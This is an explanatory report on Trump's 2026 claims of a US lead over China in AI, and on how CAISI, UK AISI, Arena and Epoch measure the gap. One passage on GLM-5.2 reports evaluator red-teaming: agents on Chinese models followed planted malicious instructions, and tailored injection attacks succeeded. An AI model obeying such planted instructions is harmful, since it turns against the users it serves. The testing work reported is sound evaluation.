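# Trump's August 2026 claim that the US leads China in AI, and the talks with Xi that followed

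## What Trump said on August 19, 2026

On August 19, 2026, President Donald Trump told a group of finance, cryptocurrency and technology executives at the White House that the United States was "way ahead" of China in artificial intelligence (AI). He added that AI would probably come up when Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited on September 24. These remarks took less than a minute of a 39-minute event mostly about cryptocurrency. But the claim's accuracy matters because Trump made some version of it at least six times between March and September 2026 and used it in arguments about electricity, investment and regulation.

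American companies, mostly using private money, have concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and have built up compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute usually comes from specialized chips in data centers, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Chinese companies have focused more on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. China has also pushed to use AI across its industries, with heavy subsidies from Beijing and local governments. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks's website, describes the contrast in roughly these terms. It adds that Washington strictly controls exports of advanced chips to China, and that the two countries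 agreed in May, after Trump's trip to Beijing, to hold formal discussions on AI governance.

### The event

The gathering was officially a kickoff for the Innovation Advisory Committee, a new panel of business figures that advises the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and other derivatives. The committee first met the next afternoon. The CFTC's public notice (2026) scheduled three hours for crypto assets, AI and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of future events. *From perpetuals to compute futures* (2026), an account of the meeting by the derivatives trade body FIA, also lists compute derivatives among the subjects. The White House chose not to invite prediction market firms on August 19, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026), though the committee includes people from that industry, according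 to the law firm MoFo.

Trump read out the guest list. It included the chief executives of the crypto exchanges Coinbase and Kraken, the crypto company Ripple, the brokerage Robinhood and the stock exchange company Nasdaq. Jeff Sprecher was there for Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, along with founders of the crypto firms BitGo and Chainlink Labs and the investors Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, and Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spoke after Trump. Selig mentioned in passing that some people call compute "digital oil". Trump named no heads of AI developers and said they were coming for a separate meeting the following week.

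The guests wanted Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, which would set market rules for digital assets and divide their oversight between the SEC and the CFTC. The bill had failed to reach the Senate floor before the August recess, and according to MoFo, industry leaders spent that week lobbying the administration to get it passed before the midterm elections. Brian Armstrong of Coinbase told the meeting to expect a vote on September 15. Revell (2026), in *Trump crypto meeting signals US 'not going to slow down'*, presented the event as a meeting about the bill. The New York Times focused on Trump's own stake in the industry, which brought him $1.4 billion in income the year before. 观察者网's *特朗普急着推：国会加把劲，让我们领先中国* (2026) relayed to Chinese readers the newspaper's report that some of the guests were business partners of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. The White House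 and World Liberty deny any conflict of interest. The Washington Times (2026) puts Trump's crypto earnings since returning to office at more than $1 billion.

Trump called on Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, which he told the executives would "keep us ahead of China, keep us ahead of everyone else". He was talking about digital assets, but he argued similarly about AI, that the US is ahead and the policy under discussion will keep it there.

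### The wording

Early reports left some doubt about Trump's exact words. *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, opened with Trump saying that the United States led China "by a lot", but its later quotations included only "way ahead". The timed transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2026) includes both phrases, at different points.

About a minute in, Trump spoke of other countries competing for control of financial markets and said that the United States was "leading in every aspect, including AI", adding, "we're leading by a lot". Between the seventh and eighth minutes he listed Bitcoin, crypto, prediction markets and AI as fields in which America led, and said of AI, "we're way ahead of number two." Most foreign reports picked up his next lines: "Number two is China, and I never want to underestimate China ..." At 25 minutes, as he invited questions,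 he said again, "we're leading by a lot with AI".

Trump did say "by a lot", but he did not apply it to China by name that day. IANS joined two remarks. The difference matters little, because leading every country by a lot includes leading China by a lot. His qualifications, "right now" and the warning against underestimating China, are perhaps more interesting because headlines tend to omit them.

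According to the transcript, Trump said of Xi's visit, "We'll probably be talking about AI and a lot of other things." He was predicting a topic of conversation, not announcing an agenda or a proposal. *Трамп хочет обсудить с Си Цзиньпином развитие искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a report by the Russian agency RIA Novosti, made the remark sound firmer. Its headline describes Trump as wanting to discuss AI with Xi, and its translation has him saying the two leaders will probably talk "a lot" about AI, although "a lot" referred to the other things in the original English.

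He also gave no figure for the lead, though he told the same audience that the stock market had closed at record highs on 80 days of his term, and Atkins said 583 companies had gone public since the inauguration. The reporters in the transcript asked about Iran, Canadian tariffs, North Korea, the bond market and government purchases of Bitcoin, but none asked what the AI claim was based on.

One questioner asked what Trump would say to working-class supporters who were wary of AI. He answered that AI would create "a lot of jobs" and speed up medical discovery, and he pointed to construction work on factories and data centers. He said that if he were a mayor or a governor, he would want a data center for the jobs and tax revenue, and that places that turned one down were "going to be left behind". Three months earlier, he had said he expected AI to destroy some jobs as well as create many,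 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026). He thought then that record total employment had settled the argument, but total employment cannot show how many jobs AI added or removed, and it reaches a record in most ordinary years when the workforce is growing.

### The same claim from March to September

Trump had made a stronger version of the August claim on March 4, when seven large technology companies came to the White House to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to cover the cost of the electricity that their AI data centers need. "We're leading China," he said there. "We're leading everybody by a lot." The Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) picks up mid-sentence because the video has a gap just before these words, but the National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* includes the missing opening,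 in which Trump said the United States leads "the world in AI by a lot". He used the lead as a reason for companies to build their own power plants. He told one of the executives that the companies could not build at all without the arrangement, and that it would keep America's AI infrastructure the most advanced on the planet.

On May 4, Trump spoke to small-business owners about money coming into the country. According to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he cited $18 trillion of investment, mentioned new car plants and AI plants, and immediately added, "we're leading China in AI". He credited the investment largely to his election and to tariffs, so he was using the AI lead as another sign that his economic program was working. He was due to see Xi in Beijing two weeks later and joked that he would greet him with the news. In *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads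 in AI*, Renshaw (2026) reported this for Reuters as a plan to remind a rival that the US was ahead, but the transcript marks laughter at that point, and Trump went on to speak of "very friendly competition".

A month later, on June 5, Trump cited the US lead in AI to support a different idea. He suggested to reporters on Air Force One that ordinary Americans could share in the success of AI companies, in "almost" a partnership with the public. According to CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on AI companies* (2026), he said this would make people like AI more, which mattered because the United States was "leading everybody in the world with AI" and should stay ahead. He seems to have been more worried about public opinion at home than about Chinese competition.

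On September 2, two weeks after the crypto meeting, Trump repeated the claim with a different adverb, telling travel industry executives, "AI is going up, and we're leading China in AI very substantially." The meeting lasted about 50 minutes, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2026) of that day. IANS linked the remark to a surge of investment and to Trump's wider case for faster construction, more energy, advanced manufacturing and lighter regulation. On the same day, in North Carolina, ministers from the G20 group of major economies, including China, finished a two-day meeting on emerging technologies and agreed on a joint statement.

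Trump attached no quantity to any of these phrases, and the audiences were mostly there for something else. "By a lot" in March, plain "leading" in May, "way ahead" in August and "very substantially" in September therefore do not show that the gap shrank and then widened again. The policy did change from one occasion to the next. Trump cited the lead to support a pledge on electricity bills, an economic record and a scheme for sharing AI profits. The claim had its most direct effect on what the government did in the dispute over AI regulation.

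### The lead as an argument about rules

In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI but postponed it. He said in the Oval Office that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he wanted to avoid anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order. It asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, and the article on Senator Jim Banks' website described it as a shift away from a hands-off policy that had put innovation first. The order's voluntary terms may explain how Trump reconciled the two decisions, since companies can decline requests they think would slow them down.

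On August 19, Trump said, "We want to regulate," but "not regulation that's going to stifle a very important industry." He thought the industry might be bigger than the internet. As an example of government help, he cited quick approval for companies that build their own power plants. He did not describe any rule he would accept or reject.

In September Trump quarreled openly with some of the AI industry's leaders. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also argued that strong leadership should be the main guardrail, rather than a broad new set of rules, and that excessive restrictions would weaken the country against China, according to a summary in ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday on safety* (2026). But on September 27 he had a late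 dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was among those warning about AI. It was Trump's first one-to-one meeting with the head of a leading AI company, and the White House planned a larger meeting with AI executives for two days later.

After that his language softened, though not steadily. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully, but said in the same remarks that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means something light or voluntary, like the May order, but Trump has not explained how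 guardrails differ from robust regulation.

Trump's claim that the United States leads China in AI is in tension with his warning that guardrails would leave it "far behind." A large lead would leave room for rules that slow American companies somewhat, so if guardrails would put the country far behind, its lead cannot be very large. Both views can hold only if China catches up quickly whenever American companies slow down, or if a small lead today grows into a much larger one later, so that every lost month matters. Either premise might be right, but Trump has argued for neither, and the size of the lead does not establish them.

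His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had drawn a different conclusion from the same claim in June, when he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". On this view, the lead gives the US bargaining power, which is a reason to talk to Beijing. Bessent also called China getting ahead the technology's "biggest risk", which is hard to reconcile with the comfortable lead Trump describes unless Bessent thinks the US could lose it.

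### What "ahead" could mean

Trump did not name a measure, so anyone checking the claim has to choose one. There are at least four possible measures, and a country can lead on one while trailing on another.

The most obvious reading is that American companies have better models. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. A model may be strong at programming and ordinary at something else, so the choice of tasks can affect the size of the gap and sometimes which country leads. Companies in both countries also have unreleased models, which a comparison of public models misses. A gap in points is hard to interpret until someone converts it into time, because a gap that looks large on a chart may take a competitor only a few months to close.

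Being ahead could also mean having more compute. This is closer to what Selig meant when he said that America must dominate compute markets "to win the AI race", and IANS reports the administration's view that staying ahead takes chips, data centers and electricity as well as better models. Compute is an input that lets a country train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, but it does not guarantee that the country does them well. A country with fewer GPUs may get more out of each, or learn from what the leader has already built.

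Wider use is a separate matter, and China's preference for open-weight models helps it there. People can download such a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, so it may spread further than a stronger model that its maker offers only as a paid service. China's effort to bring AI into its factories also helps, since a country with the second-best models could still have more businesses that depend on them.

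Finally, "ahead" could refer to the military strength or wealth a country gains from AI. At the March roundtable Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the nation that leads in AI "will be the military superpower", and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio wanted AI dominance to benefit the armed forces and manufacturing. Much of what Trump cited on August 19 also concerned benefits: construction jobs, tax revenue and medical discoveries. He did not compare the performance of American and Chinese models. Of the four meanings, this one is the hardest to measure, because AI's contribution to an economy or an army is difficult to separate from other factors, and because the benefits may come years after the models do.

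They also need not be in proportion to the lead. In June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave the example of one side getting a model that finds holes in software six days before the other side gets one. The United States could use those six days to plug the holes if it were first, while China could use them to exploit the holes. Few people would call a six-day lead "way ahead", but on Mast's account it could still be enough to matter.

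## Government tests of Chinese and American models

The US government publishes its own comparisons of American and Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI put the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the best American ones, and its July results imply a lag of about six months for a newer Chinese model. The United States therefore leads on these tests, but whether it is "way ahead" depends on how reliable the method is and how much AI changes in half a year.

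Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first evaluation, published that September, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model won on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The announcement included no estimate of how many months behind DeepSeek was.

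Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, the best DeepSeek model in the September tests. The size of the improvement varied by test. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, both Chinese models solved 40% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, the gain was more than modest, with Kimi K2 Thinking solving 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking also slightly outscored GPT-5 on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

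### How CAISI turns scores into months

By May 2026 CAISI was combining such results into one number per model. It adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers from many students to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. A question that only the best students get right, for example, is probably hard. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

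In the version CAISI chose, every model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, whatever the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large grid of results. The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (δ), so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. A model's rating can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another model's rating from the same fit.

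Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it treats tasks as differing only in difficulty. More elaborate versions also allow some tasks to separate strong AI models from weak ones more sharply than others do. CAISI says it preferred the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicted results well, but this version assumes that a single ability explains an AI model's performance at everything from algebra to hacking.

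CAISI rates the models' abilities on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and plots each rating against the model's release date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of how it then calculates the lag. A model counts as frontier if it rates higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. Another way to measure the lag is to count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model it most resembles.

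### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The first model to get a published lag this way was DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that CAISI (2026) tested in April and reported on at the start of May. CAISI ran its own copy on rented GPUs with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to make sure that a faulty set-up was not holding the model back. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains:

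| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
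| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All domains | Fitted rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. The fitted ratings have margins of error of 27 to 46 points. CAISI calculated them from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, more than this table shows. It gave each domain the same weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as abstract reasoning, which has one test in the table. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The trend lines also put the Chinese frontier roughly eight months behind the American one.

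By CAISI's rule of thumb, a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 multiplies them by about 12. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about six times in ten. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should almost never fail, but the improvement is less than five percentage points.

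This partly explains the near-tie in mathematics. The three tests use high school competition problems, and both models solve nearly all of them. On the 55 problems from PUMaC, the Princeton competition, their scores are identical. Tests this easy cannot reveal much of a gap. But DeepSeek V4 also beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests despite rating 199 points below it overall, so it may be better at mathematics than at other things, which a single ability score cannot show.

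Most of the American advantage comes from three of the nine benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than 7 on the other six. DeepSeek's technical report left those three out, which is a large part of why its own figures show the model matching American ones only about two months old. CAISI considers the ARC-AGI-2 set and PortBench uncontaminated, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions, even by accident. The wide gaps on them could mean that public benchmarks overstate Chinese models' abilities, or that these tests measure something DeepSeek V4 is bad at. Either way, the eight-month gap would be smaller without these tests.

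The size of the gap in points also depends heavily on timing. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and rated 261 points above Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. Opus 4.6's odds were three times as good as DeepSeek V4's, while GPT-5.5's were twelve times as good. The table has no rating for GPT-5.4, so the American frontier just before GPT-5.5 may have been somewhat higher than Opus 4.6's 999. Even so, the lag in months is a steadier measure because it grows only as time passes without a Chinese model catching up, whereas one new release can nearly double the gap in points.

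CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which rated slightly lower, on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more. In a September 2025 comparison, an American model had matched DeepSeek's best at an average cost 35% lower.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2. In its July assessment, CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. CAISI rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, CAISI rated it on par with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months.

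The scores hardly show that China was catching up, even though the gap fell from eight months to six. On seven of the eight benchmarks that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 both took, they scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2's only clear advantage was on CTF-Archive, where it scored 39% against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4. CAISI had also added a new cybersecurity benchmark to its July results and dropped abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done badly. When models are this close, a small difference in ability or a change of benchmark can change which American model they match, and so move the gap by several months.

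Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, below even the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

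Security was one area in which a Chinese model had clearly improved. In September 2025, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. None of the publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. But when CAISI searched for attacks tailored to each model, it found ones that worked on GLM-5.2 sooner than on closed American models. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than those American models did.

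Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on July 16 and did well on public leaderboards. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cybersecurity. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the most serious level of exploit on about half of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while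 the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

The institutes did not estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, and their results make one hard to infer. Its overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. The American scores used for comparison were also changing quickly. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had listed a best ExploitBench score of 57%, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and a score of 41% for GPT-5.5. If the two sets of scores are comparable, Kimi K3 was not far behind GPT-5.5, a model about three months older, and much further behind the newest American models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 may have learned from the outputs of an American model that refuses advanced hacking requests, which is another reason for caution about extending the result to other skills.

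The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which makes sense for finding out which country's developers can build the stronger model. But the public gets the American models with those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The gap between what an ordinary user could get from an American model and from Kimi K3 is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

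### The British estimate

UK AISI has also done its own measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In 2026 this gap has been nearly the same as China's lag behind the United States in cybersecurity, because the open-weight models it tested were Chinese and the closed ones American. The two gaps would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American one released a leading open-weight model.

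UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier as of July 2026, down from six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 like one released five months before. The gaps were wider on simulated network attacks, which require a model to carry out a long plan. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. UK AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

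UK AISI's other estimates are similar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data and put open models four to eight months behind in general. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said they might be five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The most useful agreement between CAISI and UK AISI is that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which CAISI measured with its own benchmarks and UK AISI with its short tasks. The two are partners and share research, so their results are not fully independent, but UK AISI has no obvious reason to inflate an American lead. It also has a strong record as a tester. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that documents accompanying recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found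 and none that CAISI found.

### Objections to the figures

Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's work. PortBench is secret and only a few parties have access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions, yet these two tests account for much of the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since published tests soon end up in training data. To answer the suspicion that it picked tests to make China look bad, CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by result. That is a good rule, but anyone who did not see the list beforehand has to take CAISI's word for it, and the suite changed between May and July.

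The results are easier to trust because the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built ARC-AGI-2, and because CTF-Archive, the third test with a wide gap, is public. But CTF-Archive is weaker support than it looks, because DeepSeek V4 attempted only some of the tasks and CAISI used its item response model to estimate the overall score of 32%. That model assumes that one ability explains everything a system does, which is part of what a critic would dispute.

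A second complaint concerns the limit on how much work a model can do on each task. CAISI caps the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, at 1 million for each PortBench or CTF-Archive task and 500,000 for each SWE-Bench Verified task, counting output in full and input at a discount. It applies the same limits and supporting software to every model so that the scores are comparable. But the same token limit can cost much more with one model than with another. UK AISI estimated that one run of its network test, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. For the price of one Opus 4.6 run, a user could run DeepSeek V4 about 70 times and keep the best attempt, at least on tasks where success is easy to recognize.

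More tokens alone do not seem to change how open models compare with closed ones much. When UK AISI raised its limit on short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. However, UK AISI did not try to tune its set-up for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

CAISI's cost comparison is fair but narrow. To choose an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4, CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding the expensive models in advance guaranteed that the price difference would look moderate. UK AISI instead used Opus 4.5, the closed model that DeepSeek V4 matched on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 cost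 28 cents, though these figures are based on advertised prices and real costs may differ. A company already willing to use a small American model would therefore save little by switching to DeepSeek V4, while one paying for Anthropic's best model could save a great deal.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that CAISI may not be independent. It belongs to a department whose secretary presents CAISI's findings as proof of American dominance, and NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's latest executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July.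 If officials can decide which results are published, those results could mislead even if every score is correct.

Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes disarray at CAISI. One leader lost the job after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models, though Trump's action plan called for them. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking included such results, but its reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 did not.

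None of this looks like an effort to exaggerate the American lead. Leaving out evidence of censorship makes Chinese models look better. CAISI also reported in May that DeepSeek had become cheaper than a comparable American model, which undercut one of the findings Lutnick had celebrated, and its July match for GLM-5.2 implied a shorter lag than before. CAISI probably reported its scores honestly. "Dominates" is Lutnick's own description, and it fits the network test results far better than the mathematics results.

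### What the published tests leave out

CAISI's published comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI tests some American models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It has no publicly known agreement of this kind with Chinese developers. Officials may therefore know more than the charts show about the most advanced American models, but little about the most advanced Chinese ones. Release dates also depend on company decisions. If an American company spends three months on safety checks and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, the charts will show a lag three months shorter than the actual lag in development.

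Benchmarks also measure what a model is capable of, and may miss how it behaves in unusual circumstances. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model's score, high or low, would not show whether it has such a problem.

The figures are also becoming outdated. CAISI appears to have published no evaluation of a Chinese model after Kimi K3. In October Moonshot announced a successor, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the company's most capable open-weight model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also mentions recent models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped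 publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

An evaluation of these models would be especially informative because it could show whether any of them has matched the jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Those jumps were among the largest UK AISI had ever recorded, and the institute warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat them. If that lag had held, a Chinese model would have matched the two American models between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 had not done so in July, and CAISI has published nothing since then that would show whether another Chinese model has.

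## Public rankings and expert estimates of the gap

Public measures of the gap varied much more in 2026 than the government's did. By different measures, the best Chinese model was level with the best American one, a few weeks behind it or about seven months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and from how people convert score differences into percentages or months. On the broadest measures, China's strongest model was roughly four to six months behind when Trump spoke in August. That is better evidence for his claim that the US leads than for the claim that it is "way ahead".

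### Stanford's 2.7%

The best-known small estimate came from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the survey, put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure is based on Elo scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a preview model from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

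The difference of 39 points has a definite meaning. On an Elo scale, the share of direct comparisons that the higher-rated model should win is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters should therefore prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time and ByteDance's model about 44% of the time.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no such meaning because an Elo scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the scores would predict the same votes, but the American lead would become 39 divided by 464, or 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the lead would be 1.6%. The Next Web also compared the 2.7% with the May 2023 gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks. Those gaps are in a different unit, so the comparison cannot show how far the American lead has fallen.

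Still, 56% is a small advantage. OpenAI's best model trailed Anthropic's by 22 points, more than half of ByteDance's deficit, and OpenAI was still considered a contender. But models with similar Arena ratings can differ greatly in ability. Many of the questions people ask there are probably easy enough for both models, in which case the votes depend on style. In March, DeepSeek's best model trailed Opus 4.6 by 79 points on Arena. The newer DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 199 points in CAISI's ratings, which use the same 400-point scale but are based on difficult tasks with right answers. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

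### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics, which resemble CAISI's but give each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. In symbols, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

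σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the slope and σ is the same function that CAISI uses. The steeper the slope, the better the benchmark separates models of similar strength. The fit works even if some models have skipped some tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count. Like CAISI's method, though, it assumes that one number can describe a model's general ability.

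The ECI scale is as arbitrary as Arena's (GPT-5 is fixed at 150), but Epoch AI also reports the gap in months. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

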